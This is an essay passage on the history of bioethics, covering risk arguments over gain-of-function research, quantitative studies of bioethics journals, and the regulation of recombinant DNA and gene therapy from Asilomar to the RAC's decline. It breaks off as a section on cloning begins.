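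Calculating expected value also doesn't settle which ends count or how much risk is acceptable. Selgelid asks whether scientific knowledge is valuable in itself or only for the lives it saves, and no measurement can answer that. In his invented example, forgoing a bird flu experiment leads to 10 million expected deaths and doing it leads to 9.66 million, which is 340,000 fewer. But the experiment also brings a 6 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic that kills 2.5 billion people. Many people would refuse that gamble, just as they would refuse to stake $100,000 on a die for a slightly favourable average return. Another rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It would forbid the experiment no matter how unlikely the disaster was or how many lives the research would save.

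Selgelid answers that in a democracy, policy should reflect the public's values and attitude to risk. That reopens the argument about which goals to pursue, which John Evans said commissions had dropped. Pinker takes longer and healthier life as the goal and dismisses dignity as nebulous, but someone can care about dignity without miscalculating the benefits and harms.

Supporters of review add that it protects public trust, on which research depends. Eyal told the OHRP workshop that ignoring third parties might damage this trust, and several scientists in Selgelid's survey of the debate feared that an accident would provoke a backlash against their field. If so, a short delay now could prevent a longer one later. But this argument supports only review that catches real dangers, because slow review of harmless work frustrates scientists without making anyone safer. Undark's *The Long, Contentious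 Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports that, according to virologists, changing policies had delayed or discouraged even lower-risk studies of influenza and coronaviruses.

### Which mistake is harder to undo

A person can accept parts of both arguments. In *Pinker on the moral imperative for bioethics*, Fernandez Lynch (2015) liked the idea of welcoming new science unless there was strong reason to worry, though she thought Pinker's claim too broad. Six years later she spoke at the OHRP workshop on limiting the risks that research imposes on people who have not consented. These positions are compatible if the strong reason to worry is a harm that nobody could stop once it began.

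Pinker wrote that "foreseeable harms can be dealt with as they arise". This is plausible for a gene therapy that injures its first patients, because doctors can stop giving it, but much less so for a virus, which would keep spreading after the laboratory closed. Ord made the same point about existential catastrophes, which would leave humanity no chance to learn from its mistake. A government that wrongly delays a treatment can at least reverse the decision the following year.

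Supporters of faster research can answer that a later change of policy cannot help patients who died in the meantime, and that governments often fail to make the change. The loss of the Ethics Advisory Board, for example, blocked federal funding for research on in vitro fertilisation throughout the 1980s. Patients harmed by such a delay may never know that a treatment was possible, so they are unlikely to campaign for it.

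The disagreement is sharpest where the delayed research might prevent a pandemic. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Selgelid discusses, argued that a rule against any course of action that might end in disaster would forbid both doing such research and not doing it. People who expect the next pandemic to come from a laboratory will think wrongly approving an experiment is harder to reverse than getting a vaccine a year too late, while people who expect it to come from nature will think the opposite.

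## Did the field's priorities change?

Evans complained that bioethicists stopped asking what technology is for. This is partly a claim about history, as is the complaint that they neglected people outside the experiment. Selected books and reports can support such claims, but Wolpe, who thought the journals were full of argument about ends, could have selected others to support his view. Researchers can now test part of what both sides say by using computers to count the subjects of thousands of articles.

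### Counting subjects by computer

Bystranowski, Dranseika and Żuradzki (2022) made the broadest count, in *Half a century of bioethics and philosophy of medicine*. They asked 27 academics to name the field's key journals and took the seven mentioned most often, including *Bioethics*, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* and the *Hastings Center Report*. From these they collected about 19,450 articles, commentaries, letters and reviews, dating from 1971 to early 2021.

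They then used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts, without being given a list of subjects. If "embryo", "stem cell" and "egg" often appear together, the program groups them as a topic, and a researcher reads the words and names the topic. The program also estimates how much of each text belongs to each topic. For example, it might classify an article about paying women for eggs as half embryo research, a third payment and the rest consent. A topic's share of the literature in a period is its average share across all the texts from that period.

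The researchers ran ten versions, with between 30 and 120 topics, and chose the one with 100 because its topics made the most sense. They discarded three topics that reflected only habits of style, such as British spelling, and set aside six that described a method or a type of writing, such as book reviews. They grouped the remaining 91 into eight clusters. A program did most of the grouping, but the researchers moved ten topics by hand, so the cluster totals depend more on their judgment than the figures for single topics do.

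### What grew and what shrank

These are some of the largest changes they found.

| Topic | Share of texts, 1976–85 | Share of texts, 2011–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancement | 0.03% | 0.97% |
| Public health emergencies | 0.04% | 0.96% |
| Taking part in research | 0.19% | 1.83% |
| International research | 0.18% | 1.34% |
| Medical confidentiality | 4.37% | 0.62% |
| Health law | 4.04% | 1.27% |
| History | 3.26% | 0.46% |
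| Occupational hazards | 0.94% | 0.28% |

A falling share does not always mean fewer papers, because the journals published far more in the later period.

Research ethics grew a great deal. The cluster on patients and research participants went from 13 per cent of the literature in 1976–80 to 23 per cent in 2016–20. It also covers subjects such as organ donation and circumcision, but three of its fast-growing topics were who takes part in trials, research across borders and stored tissue samples. This cluster and those on health professionals and institutions together make up more of the literature than the other five combined. Much of that work is hospital and research ethics, where Evans thinks principlism is strongest.

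Interest in genetics and embryos rose and fell with developments in the laboratory. Embryo research took up an unusually large share of the journals in the late 1980s, after the first births from in vitro fertilisation and frozen embryos, and again in 2001–05, after Dolly and the first human embryonic stem cells. The topic on germline modification and gene therapy averaged 0.42 per cent in 2009–18 and 1.28 per cent in 2019–20, just after the birth of the first gene-edited babies. A change of subject may therefore reflect what scientists had just done more than what bioethicists thought most important.

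Enhancement's share of the literature grew faster than any other topic's, to roughly 36 times its earlier level. It started from almost nothing and still made up less than 1% of the literature, but that growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that academic bioethicists lost interest in what technology is for.

The change that best fits Evans's account is the decline of the topic called history, whose share fell to about a seventh of its earlier level. The topic's most common words include "man", "nature", "soul" and "god", which are close to the vocabulary of Ramsey and Kass. Bystranowski and colleagues suggest a milder explanation. The topic's most typical texts discuss figures such as Socrates, Galen and Camus, and the field may have needed the classics when it was young, then turned to its own papers as it matured. Writers also stopped using "man" to mean humanity, which would shrink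 the topic even if their arguments stayed the same.

Autonomy takes up more than three times as much of the literature as dignity, as Evans might have predicted. But the dignity topic is largely about Kant, who based dignity on the capacity to reason, so it probably misses much of what Kass meant by the word.

The figures on justice are mixed. A topic on theories of justice and equality accounts for 1 per cent of the literature, and is not among the ten that grew most or the ten that shrank most. But the field has long argued about who gets care. Health insurance is the largest topic of all, and work on rationing peaked in the early 1990s. The share on race more than doubled in 2016–20, to 1.18 per cent. The average for 2019–20 alone was only slightly higher, so the rise must have begun before the murder of George Floyd. Much of the rise was in short commentaries, since the share among longer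 articles was only 0.70 per cent.

None of the 100 topics that Bystranowski and colleagues list in their appendix is about biosecurity, gain-of-function experiments or dual-use research, meaning work that people could use for harmful as well as peaceful purposes. The nearest topics are public health emergencies (0.64 per cent of the collection) and vaccination and infectious disease (0.85 per cent). The typical words of the first, such as "triage" and "covid", suggest hospitals in a crisis. A topic on harm and precaution is larger, at 1.43 per cent, but words like "threshold" and "minimal" fit the ordinary review of risks to research subjects at least as well as the prevention of pandemics.

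The seven journals did publish some papers on biosecurity, including the article on gain-of-function research by Nicholas Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson. The program will have spread a subject this small across several larger topics. But fairness in sport formed its own topic, the smallest of all at 0.28 per cent, so the lack of a biosecurity topic is fairly good evidence that these journals neglected the subject, though scientists and security experts were discussing it elsewhere. Bioethicists had left laboratory infections to the subject of occupational hazards, which was itself shrinking.

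### Enhancement papers and the science they cite

In *Discussions on Human Enhancement Meet Science* (2025), the same three researchers, Żuradzki, Bystranowski and Dranseika, examined what writers on enhancement cite. They selected 1,360 papers typical of five related topics: enhancement, germline modification, genetics, ecology and parents' obligations to their offspring. They traced 10,946 citations from these papers to journals in a large citation database, and 49.6 per cent of these went to journals of natural science and engineering. (They report that enhancement rose from 0.03 per cent in 1976–80 to 0.97 per cent in 2016–20, although the original figures are ten-year averages.)

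Many of the citations were to opinion pieces, so they are weak evidence of close attention to science. In a random sample of 100 documents that the papers had cited from science journals, 41 reported no empirical research. For the other 59, the researchers read the sentences around the citation. Only 20 of these passages used a specific finding from biology. Others used a finding about behaviour or society, or cited an experiment only to say that someone had done it. The science-journal item that the enhancement papers cited most was a 2015 commentary on germline editing, with 22 citations. Savulescu's essay, which argued that parents should select the best child they could have, had 80.

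Żuradzki and colleagues found no strong evidence that recent discoveries had influenced the debate, and concluded that "science-fictional habits of mind" may have shaped much of it. Their evidence supports the first conclusion better than the second. A bioethicist can follow gene editing closely and still cite only one paper on it. Also, not every argument needs laboratory results. Habermas's question about whether a child could resent her designers would be much the same whichever technique they used.

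Only three works had citations from enhancement papers in all seven journals. Two of them, Savulescu's essay and a defence of "posthuman dignity" by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, bear on Evans's claim because they are about what sort of people there ought to be. So academics were still debating ends, but often for technologies that nobody had built. A commission assessing a real clinical trial might have found little it could use in these papers.

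### The dispute over philosophy

Some philosophers in bioethics also describe a decline in the field. In *The Place of Philosophy in Bioethics Today*, Blumenthal-Barby, Aas and colleagues recall a conference session at which several leading scholars said that the field had no philosophically interesting work left. On this view, the early philosophers developed the principles and concepts, and their successors only apply them. The article defends philosophy's continuing importance, but Savulescu, who co-wrote it, had earlier been more pessimistic. In *The Philosophical Failing of Bioethics?*, Blumenthal-Barby quotes his complaint that medical ethics had become "more like a religion, with positions based on faith not argument".

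If philosophy were losing ground in bioethics, bioethicists should be citing philosophy journals less and writing less like philosophers. Bystranowski and his co-authors proposed these two tests in *The Disconnection That Wasn't* (2022). One topic they had set aside as a method consists of words philosophers use when they argue, such as "objection", "justify" and "conclusion". Its share has been growing, according to their Daily Nous guest post, *Are Philosophy's Glory Days in Bioethics Over?*, while the share of writing that defines concepts has stayed about the same.

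Bioethicists increasingly write like philosophers, but they seem to argue mainly with one another. Only about 6 per cent of the citations from the seven journals go to philosophy journals. Some classic philosophical subjects have also faded. Blumenthal-Barby and her co-authors gave the doctrine of double effect as an example of what philosophy contributes. It holds that a doctor may sometimes cause, as a foreseen side effect, a harm that would be wrong to cause on purpose. The topic that covers it now has roughly half the share it had in the early years. Felder and Magnus doubted that applying such doctrines was ever philosophy's real contribution in *A Rejection of "Applied Ethics"* (2022).

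Studies based on interviews and questionnaires did not steadily crowd out moral argument in the nine journals that *An update on the "empirical turn" in bioethics* examined. Such studies made up 14.9 per cent of papers in 2004, 22.2 per cent in 2008 and 17.8 per cent in 2015. Nearly nine-tenths of them appeared in two journals, *Nursing Ethics* and the *Journal of Medical Ethics*.

The choice of journals also affects the topic model. The *American Journal of Bioethics* started only around 2000 but supplied 27 per cent of the texts, so some apparent changes in the field may reflect the arrival of one journal with its own mix of topics. One way to avoid this is to follow a single journal, as the same team did in its 2025 history of the first fifty years of the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, but such a history also reflects the tastes of the journal's editors.

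### Asking bioethicists directly

Pierson, Gibert and colleagues (2024), in *Bioethicists Today*, surveyed American bioethicists about their moral views. They tried to reach everyone who had spoken at the field's main US conference in 2021 or 2022 or who belonged to a US training programme in bioethics. Of the 1,713 people they contacted, 824 (48 per cent) completed the survey.

Of the bioethicists surveyed, 87 per cent considered abortion ethically permissible, 59 per cent accepted that clinicians may help patients to end their lives, and only 15 per cent thought it permissible to pay people for organs such as kidneys. Bioethicists were more likely than the American public to accept abortion and less likely to accept payment for organs. This difference gives some support to Evans's warning that professionals may mistake their own values for shared ones.

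The answers about choosing embryos are the most relevant to whether bioethicists still care about ends. Most respondents (82 per cent) accepted choosing between embryos to avoid a somewhat painful medical condition, but only 22 per cent accepted it for traits such as eye colour or height. Safety and consent cannot easily explain this gap, because clinics could use much the same procedure and the parents agree in both cases. Many respondents apparently thought the purpose mattered, but the question did not ask for reasons, and some may have been thinking of fairness instead.

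Respondents' general moral commitments also predicted their views on particular issues, which counts slightly against the idea that bioethicists apply the same four principles to every question.

*Bioethicists' Perspectives on Ethical Research*, a second paper from the same survey, reports broad opposition among bioethicists to publishing instructions for making viruses that could cause a pandemic. They evidently had views on biosecurity, even though their leading journals had seldom discussed it. But the survey cannot show whether opinion has changed, because nobody asked bioethicists the same questions in 1975.

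### What a direct test would look like

A topic model counts subjects, whereas Evans's claim is about how people argue. One article on germline editing might be about whether parents should design their children at all, and another about how many accidental mutations a trial could tolerate, but both would count towards the same topic. Bystranowski and colleagues give religion as an example of the problem. Its share fell only slightly, from 0.98 to 0.75 per cent, but the model would not distinguish an article that drew on a religious tradition from one that dismissed it.

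Another problem is that the trends begin in 1976, so they leave out the 1960s debate, which Evans's own citation analysis covered. They also come from journals rather than commissions, so his narrower claim about people who write rules could be true even if every journal article were about what technology is for.

A better test would follow one technology, such as germline modification, through commission reports, congressional hearings and journal articles from about 1960. Readers who did not know a passage's date or author would mark whether it questioned the goal or took the goal as given and discussed only the means. At least two people would read each passage and report how often they disagreed, especially since Ritola found Evans himself inconsistent about the distinction. Żuradzki and colleagues have shown that such close reading is practical on a small scale. One of them read the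 passages around all 59 citations in their sample and consulted a co-author about eight difficult ones.

If Evans is right, argument about goals should decline from the 1970s on, and more in commission documents than in the journals. A similar decline in both would suggest a cause other than the needs of officials. If there were no decline in either, that would vindicate Wolpe. Kass's Council set out to debate goals, so its reports would be a useful check on the method. If the readers found no more argument about goals in them than in the National Commission's reports, they would probably be measuring the wrong thing.

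## Recombinant DNA and gene therapy: did narrowing the question to safety produce good rules?

Recombinant DNA is a good place to look for the change Evans described, because people have argued about it for fifty years in letters, hearings, commission reports and binding rules. In 1971 some biologists already wondered whether there were genetic changes that nobody should make. The 1976 rules dealt with keeping engineered microbes inside the laboratory. When religious leaders raised that larger question in the 1980s, the committee that ran the safety rules ended up answering part of it.

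### A pause that scientists chose

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz wanted to see whether the virus's DNA would multiply in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She described the plan that June on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. An alarmed instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted his colleagues and put off that part of the work.

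Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during most of the controversy, writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that some of those colleagues thought there was a line in manipulating genes that nobody should cross until scientists knew more. He adds that Berg met Leon Kass at a dinner in 1970, and that the two later exchanged letters about their conversation. Berg therefore knew about the foundational question before he helped to set it aside.

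Scientists also discussed early on who might be harmed. At a meeting on tumour viruses in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale said that five or ten deaths might be "a small price" for controlling cancer. James Watson replied that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the experiments.

Later that year Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen showed how easily researchers could splice DNA from different sources and grow it in *E. coli*. Scientists who heard about the work at a conference in June voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and Berg chaired the resulting committee. In a letter published in July 1974, he and his colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.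 They also called for an international meeting and asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee. The NIH established the RAC that October.

The pause was voluntary, but nobody is known to have broken it, according to *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's history for the national commission that studied cloning in 1997. Everything the Berg committee asked for concerned physical hazards.

### Matching the laboratory to the risk

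About 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in February 1975. Berg had chosen the final list of participants. The organisers had left weapons and ethics off the agenda, as Jasanoff and her co-authors later complained, so the genetic alteration of human beings was not up for discussion. On the third day the participants received an open letter in which Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, asked for the pause to continue until the public had a say. Fredrickson records that the conference never formally discussed the letter. That evening a panel of lawyers told the scientists that the government would insist on a role and that victims of an accident could sue. The lawyers' warnings seem to have made the scientists more determined to agree on something by noon the next day.

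*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) records the participants' agreement that the effectiveness of containment should "match, as closely as possible, the estimated risk". Physical containment uses barriers such as air locks and filters. Biological containment, which the biologist Sydney Brenner championed at the meeting, uses bacteria and carriers of DNA that are too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The two could partly replace each other, so a researcher with a weaker microbe might need a less elaborate building.

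| Level of risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, access for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that makes a spray |
| Moderate | Copying unidentified pieces of mammalian DNA in bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, weakened microbes |
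| High | Making a virulent human germ resistant to more drugs | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested microbes |

The participants rated mammalian DNA as riskier than DNA from frogs or insects because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Researchers could relax the precautions once they had established exactly what a piece of DNA contained. The participants agreed to defer a few experiments, including any with DNA from highly dangerous germs or with genes for toxins.

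These ratings were largely guesses, and Berg and colleagues presented them as provisional, to be raised or lowered as evidence came in. Only four or five people voted against the statement. They included Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted the pause to end without rigid categories, and Joshua Lederberg, who feared that such recommendations would harden into legislation. Lederberg had objected in 1968 to a commission that would prescribe morals, and he seems to have distrusted fixed safety rules for a similar reason.

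### Cambridge and Congress

The RAC adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the next day, and the NIH issued full Guidelines in June 1976. The Guidelines bound researchers who took federal money, and companies said they followed them voluntarily.

That summer Harvard was planning a laboratory for the riskier experiments, and Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, warned that scientists might produce an incurable disease, "even a monster". The city council halted such work and appointed a review board of local residents, none of whom did recombinant DNA research. They included a structural engineer, a physician and a former mayor. In January 1977, after months of hearings, they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH Guidelines, with some extra safeguards. The council wrote these recommendations into an ordinance that covered companies as well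 as universities. By 1979, New York, Maryland and five towns had followed the Cambridge model.

Cambridge complicates the claim that scientists reached their conclusion because they controlled the question. Laypeople there had the power to refuse, and they came to much the same conclusion. But the council had asked them about safety. The board wrote that the deeper philosophical issues were outside its charge, and called for a national debate on whether all knowledge is worth pursuing. Public control of a decision does not by itself lead people to discuss ultimate ends.

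Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978. Senator Kennedy's bill would have set up a regulatory commission of six lay members and five scientists. At a House hearing on ethics, the California health official Marc Lappé made the broader argument that scientific data alone were not sufficient grounds for policy (House Committee on Science and Technology, *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research*, 1977). If researchers found genetic differences in how easily groups of children learned, he said, a society could still choose to teach all children alike for the sake of mutual trust.

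None of the bills passed. Scientists had lobbied hard against them, but the evidence was changing too. A meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, had responded to the Berg letter with a 16-page memorandum calling for stricter limits on some work. In 1977, after many months of trying to breed a safer strain, he told the NIH that he no longer thought the ordinary one dangerous. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill that autumn. Since the lobbying and the new evidence arrived together, it is hard to say which defeated the legislation.

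### How well the safety rules worked

The NIH began to relax the Guidelines substantially at the end of 1978. *Splicing Life*, the President's Commission's 1982 report, stated that nobody had yet found any injury caused by a gene-spliced organism. For most experiments, the burden of proof had shifted from researchers showing safety to opponents showing danger. In 1982 the RAC considered making the rules voluntary but decided against it. Some members worried that states and towns would respond to voluntary rules by writing stricter ones of their own.

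The clean record is weaker evidence for the rules than it looks, because if the laboratory strain was harmless, nobody would have been hurt even without rules. The better evidence is that scientists mostly obeyed the rules and that the NIH could correct them. An early breach shows both a drawback of the system and its flexibility. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher in San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene, the first mammalian gene anyone had copied this way. He had used a DNA carrier that the RAC had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified, and he had misunderstood the difference. He destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified carrier, which was less safe. Cook-Deegan notes that the NIH certified the safer carrier that July, whereas Congress would hardly have amended a statute in four months.

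By the four tests, the safety argument did shape these rules. It came first, the Guidelines were built around it, and they loosened as estimates of the danger fell, as Evans's theory predicts for rules based only on safety. Their reach fits the argument poorly, because it depended on who funded the research, which doesn't change how dangerous a microbe is. The scientists' wish to avoid legislation is a serious rival explanation for why the rules were agency guidelines, but it does not explain why they required more containment for mammalian DNA than for frog DNA.

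### The churches ask who will decide

In June 1980 the Supreme Court allowed a patent on a living bacterium designed to break down oil. A few days later the leaders of the Synagogue Council of America, the United States Catholic Conference and the mainly Protestant National Council of Churches wrote to President Carter about genetic engineering, warning that "those who would play God will be tempted as never before."

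The phrase became famous, but most of their letter was about authority and fairness. They asked who would determine what was good for humanity, who would control the experiments, and who would benefit or suffer. They also worried about safety, because people could ban a chemical such as DDT but might be unable to recall an organism that reproduced. They wanted representatives of "a broad spectrum of our society" to consider the matter and advise the government, but did not ask for a ban. Carter's science adviser passed the letter to the President's Commission, which agreed to study the use of gene splicing on human beings.

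In July 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, inserted genes into the bone marrow cells of two patients with beta thalassaemia, one in Israel and one in Italy. His university's review board had refused permission because it wanted more animal research first. The treatment apparently neither helped nor harmed the patients. Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. Cook-Deegan thinks Cline's more serious offence was breaking the rules on human subjects, but the case also persuaded officials that gene therapy needed national review.

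### What *Splicing Life* did with "playing God"

The commissioners asked the three religious organisations to appoint scholars who could explain what was distinctively religious about their concern. None of them said that gene splicing was wrong in itself. The scholars described human beings as co-creators with God, and said that people had a duty to use their powers for good but could also misuse them.

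The President's Commission then examined the phrase and argued, as Ritola later would, that it covers either everything people do to nature or nothing. The commissioners added that farmers had already crossed species boundaries by breeding mules. They read what remained as a warning that people cannot foresee all the consequences of what they do, and took this as a reason to be careful but not to stop.

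Evans thinks this turned a religious idea into one about safety. The scholars' answers are a partial defence, since the organisations that had used the phrase did not claim that the technique was forbidden. But the argument about mules is inadequate, because the people who feared crossing species were mostly worried about human beings. The commissioners recognised this. They discussed part-human, part-animal creatures that people might breed as slaves, and said that the question of what makes humans distinctive deserved serious study. They also admitted that weighing risks against benefits "makes little sense" to someone who objects to the act itself. Near the end they asked, but did not answer, the foundational question of "by what standards, and toward what objectives" people should guide the new powers.

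The discussion in *Splicing Life* is thicker than Evans's account suggests, but its recommendations are mostly procedural. The commissioners thought that somatic therapy resembled other new treatments and that existing standards could largely handle it. They wanted especially close scrutiny of inherited changes and were wary of enhancement. They doubted that the country could abandon genetic engineering even if it wanted to, because scientists and investors would go abroad. Congress held hearings on the report, and a writer for The Christian Science Monitor complained in *Gene splicing* that the emphasis there was on how to proceed, not whether to.

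The RAC was already eight years old when *Splicing Life* appeared, although some accounts say the report led to its creation. The committee had begun as a technical body, and Joseph Califano, Carter's health secretary, had added members of the public. The President's Commission wanted a "next generation" RAC that would consider the intended uses of gene splicing as well as laboratory accidents. It would also be independent of the NIH, which both funded and regulated the research. One option was a separate Genetic Engineering Commission of 11 to 15 members, most of whom could be non-scientists.

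Congress never set up that commission, though a bill from Representative Al Gore eventually led to the short-lived Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee. In a much smaller change, the RAC, still inside the NIH, took on the new subject of human gene therapy in 1984, forming a working group under LeRoy Walters, an ethicist at Georgetown University.

### A resolution its signers read differently

In June 1983 about 75 people, most of them religious leaders, signed a resolution against engineering specific traits into the human germline. The signers included 22 Catholic bishops and the television preacher Jerry Falwell. The resolution was organised by Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner who had co-written *Who Should Play God?* Rifkin argued that there was no logical place to stop. If doctors altered genes to cure diabetes and sickle cell disease, he asked, why not short sight, colour blindness or left-handedness?

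Hilts (1983) reported in the Washington Post article *Clergymen Ask Ban on Efforts To Alter Genes* that the signers did not all agree with the resolution they had signed. James Draper, the president of the Southern Baptist Convention, opposed genetic engineering even as a cure. Rabbi Wolfe Kelman, who led an association of Conservative rabbis, would accept work of direct benefit to "some living human being". A spokesman for Falwell's Moral Majority had no objection to curing disease and suggested a federal commission. John Allin, the head of the Episcopal Church, saw the resolution as a way to start a national discussion.

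Scientists and officials were angry. David Baltimore, who had helped to organise Asilomar, accused the signers of ignoring the suffering of future children, although he agreed with much of the resolution "on technical grounds". Alexander Capron, who had directed the staff of the President's Commission, compared the resolution to crying fire in a crowded theatre and complained that it lumped together treatments that were close at hand and much more distant possibilities.

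Capron's complaint was a fair criticism of Rifkin's argument, which moved from treating a patient to redesigning the species without marking the difference. Separating somatic from germline changes would satisfy Kelman, because somatic therapy treats a living person, but it would not satisfy Draper. It also leaves open Rifkin's question about where cures end and improvements begin, since doctors could in principle use somatic changes for either.

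### One limit among a hundred questions

In 1985 the RAC adopted the working group's main product, Points to Consider, a list of more than a hundred questions for anyone who wanted to try gene therapy on people. To answer its questions about safety, procedure and justice, researchers had to explain why the disease was suitable, what the animal experiments had shown, how they would choose patients fairly and what they would tell them.

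One sentence set a substantive limit in a procedural document. It said that the RAC would consider somatic therapy but would "not at present entertain" proposals for germline alterations. A research team could not get past this limit with better consent forms or more animal data, because the committee would not review the proposal. Cook-Deegan credits the wording to James Childress, co-author of the textbook on the four principles. When the Council for Responsible Genetics, a watchdog group, asked for a ban in 1985, the RAC's working group kept Childress's wording.

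It is hard to show which argument produced this limit, because both the religious objections and the President's Commission's technical ones came before it. Inserted genes landed at random places in an embryo's DNA and could cause new defects. If both parents carried a recessive disease, only one embryo in four would have it, so doctors who treated every embryo would endanger three healthy ones for each sick one. The sentence itself gives no reason for the limit, and "at present" would suit either someone waiting for a safer method or someone who feared eugenics and wanted to avoid a fight.

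The limit's scope does not settle the matter either, because the RAC dealt with recombinant DNA and had no authority over inherited changes made in other ways. In 1995 Donald Rubinstein and colleagues proposed helping women with diseases of the mitochondria, small structures in the cell that carry their own genes and pass from mother to child. Doctors would move the nucleus of the woman's egg into a donor's egg, and any daughter would pass the donor's mitochondria to her own children. This would change the germline without splicing any DNA, so the RAC would not normally have reviewed it, though a rule designed to protect human inheritance would have covered it.

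The limit on germline changes also held back no work at the time, because nobody was ready to attempt them. It outlasted the early containment rules and was still in place at the end of 1996, by which time the RAC had considered 149 proposals for somatic gene transfer. Its survival would support Evans's prediction about rules based on ends if germline changes had become safe in the meantime, but they had not.

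### Jesse Gelsinger and the end of RAC review

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 when he joined a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. He had a mild form of a liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood, and he controlled it with drugs and a strict diet. The trial tested safety and was not expected to help him. On 13 September doctors infused a modified cold virus carrying a working gene into the artery supplying his liver. His immune system reacted violently, and he died four days later.

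Ethical advice had helped put people like him in the trial. The researchers had considered treating newborns with the fatal form of the disease, but Arthur Caplan, who worked at the same university, advised them that parents of dying babies could not give free consent. The researchers instead recruited fairly healthy adults, who could consent but had more to lose. This partly supports Savulescu's complaint that ethics committees care too much about consent and too little about expected harm.

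Gelsinger's consent was also defective, because the form he signed left out the deaths of monkeys that had received high doses of similar viruses. Federal investigators found that the team had not properly reported serious reactions in earlier volunteers, and that his ammonia level had been higher than the trial's rules allowed. When the NIH checked other trials that used this type of virus, it found that researchers had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events.

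The RAC had discussed the trial in public in 1995. Its scientific reviewers at first thought the plan too dangerous for volunteers who were well, and the committee approved it after the researchers agreed to infuse the virus into a vein. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later had them return to infusing it into the liver artery, and nobody told the RAC. By then the committee was losing its authority. In 1996 Harold Varmus, director of the NIH, had proposed abolishing it because the FDA reviewed the same trials. After protests he kept a smaller RAC that could discuss novel trials but not approve them.

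Gelsinger's death is therefore better evidence of weak enforcement than of a badly chosen question. The rules covered safety and consent, but people did not follow them. The case also shows the value of open review, which had brought out the main objection four years earlier. Cook-Deegan had praised the RAC's openness in 1997, pointing out that its meetings were public while the FDA's reviews were not. The NIH nevertheless ended the RAC's review of individual trials in 2019, arguing that gene therapy was no longer unusual and that the FDA could oversee it. It turned the committee into a general advisory panel on new technologies.

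### Who can revise the rules

Cook-Deegan makes a strong case for rules like the RAC's. Germany had made germline alteration a crime, so a couple who wanted to avoid mitochondrial disease would need parliament to change the law. If the RAC received a good proposal, it could announce a new policy and review the proposal. Legislators who write a ban cannot foresee every use of a technique, so they may accidentally prohibit some that hardly anybody objects to.

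The same flexibility worries people who think that narrowing the question took decisions about human genetic alteration away from the public. If a committee can remove the limit by announcement, citizens who regard it as a moral boundary have no vote on it. The religious leaders of 1980 had asked for a broad public body to consider the purposes of the technology, but they eventually got a working group that reviewed proposals one at a time. Later the NIH could close even that forum on its own.

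The first reading is convincing about microbes but less so about people. Hardly anyone objected morally to a bacterium with a toad gene in it, provided it stayed in the laboratory, so it was reasonable to ask about safety first. But the RAC became responsible for the question of altering people largely because gene therapy happened to use recombinant DNA, and its members had authority over the technique rather than the purposes it might be used for. Still, "removed" is too strong a word. Cambridge showed that elected bodies could intervene, the RAC met in public, and its refusal to consider germline proposals left that decision open for others. Congress had the chance to create a body with a wider remit and failed to make one work.

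The NIH now proposes to replace the Guidelines. Under the draft policy in its *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August with comments due by 19 October, the rules would apply to laboratory research with any biohazard, genetically modified or not. They would cover unmodified disease-causing viruses but no longer cover most genetically modified plants. The NIH's comparison of the old and new rules (2026) adds that a single member of a local biosafety committee could approve some low-risk work, and that institutions would have to post accident reports online. Local committees would no longer have to approve every gene transfer trial, only those with riskier products, such as ones that can replicate or insert themselves into a patient's DNA.

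The draft policy takes the reasoning of Asilomar further than the 1976 rules did. Those rules covered gene splicing because nobody knew how dangerous it was, whereas the new policy would cover research based on how dangerous it is. A laboratory at an institution with no NIH money could still ignore the policy, as it could the old rules. The NIH's list of the most significant changes does not mention germline modification. Since 2015, a rider that Congress attaches to the FDA's budget has been the practical barrier to American trials of it.

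## Cloning and embryo research: can arguments about ends make law?

In February 1997 Ian Wilmut and his colleagues at the Roslin Institute, near Edinburgh, announced that they had cloned an adult sheep. They had removed the nucleus from a sheep's egg and replaced it with the nucleus of an udder cell from a six-year-old ewe, a method known as somatic cell nuclear transfer. They did this with 277 eggs, obtained 29 embryos fit to put into surrogate ewes, and got one lamb, Dolly. Most biologists had doubted that the nucleus of a mature cell could direct the growth of a whole mammal, and Dolly's birth suggested that the method might also work in people.

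Official debate about gene splicing had started with safety and turned to ends only later, but people objected to cloning on both grounds within days. Hardly anyone defended making a cloned child, so if arguments about ends can produce law, they should have done so here.

### Ninety days to advise a president

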